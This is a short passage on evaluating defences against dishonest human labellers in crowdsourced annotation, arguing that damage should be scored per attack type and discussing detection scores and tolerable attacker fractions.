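The defence should have to meet every pass mark, and meet the one for damage against each attack separately. If the damage were averaged across attacks, excellent results against constant liars, whom almost any method can handle, could hide a failure against selective liars, who are the most likely to cause one.

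Detection has no separate score because lower weights and extra labels can prevent the damage without identifying the attackers. It needs one if the operator plans to ban people or withhold pay.

A defence that passes a test with 10% attackers and fails one with 20% may still be worth using. The operator then knows that the other controls must keep any one group below 10% of the labels on every topic that matters.
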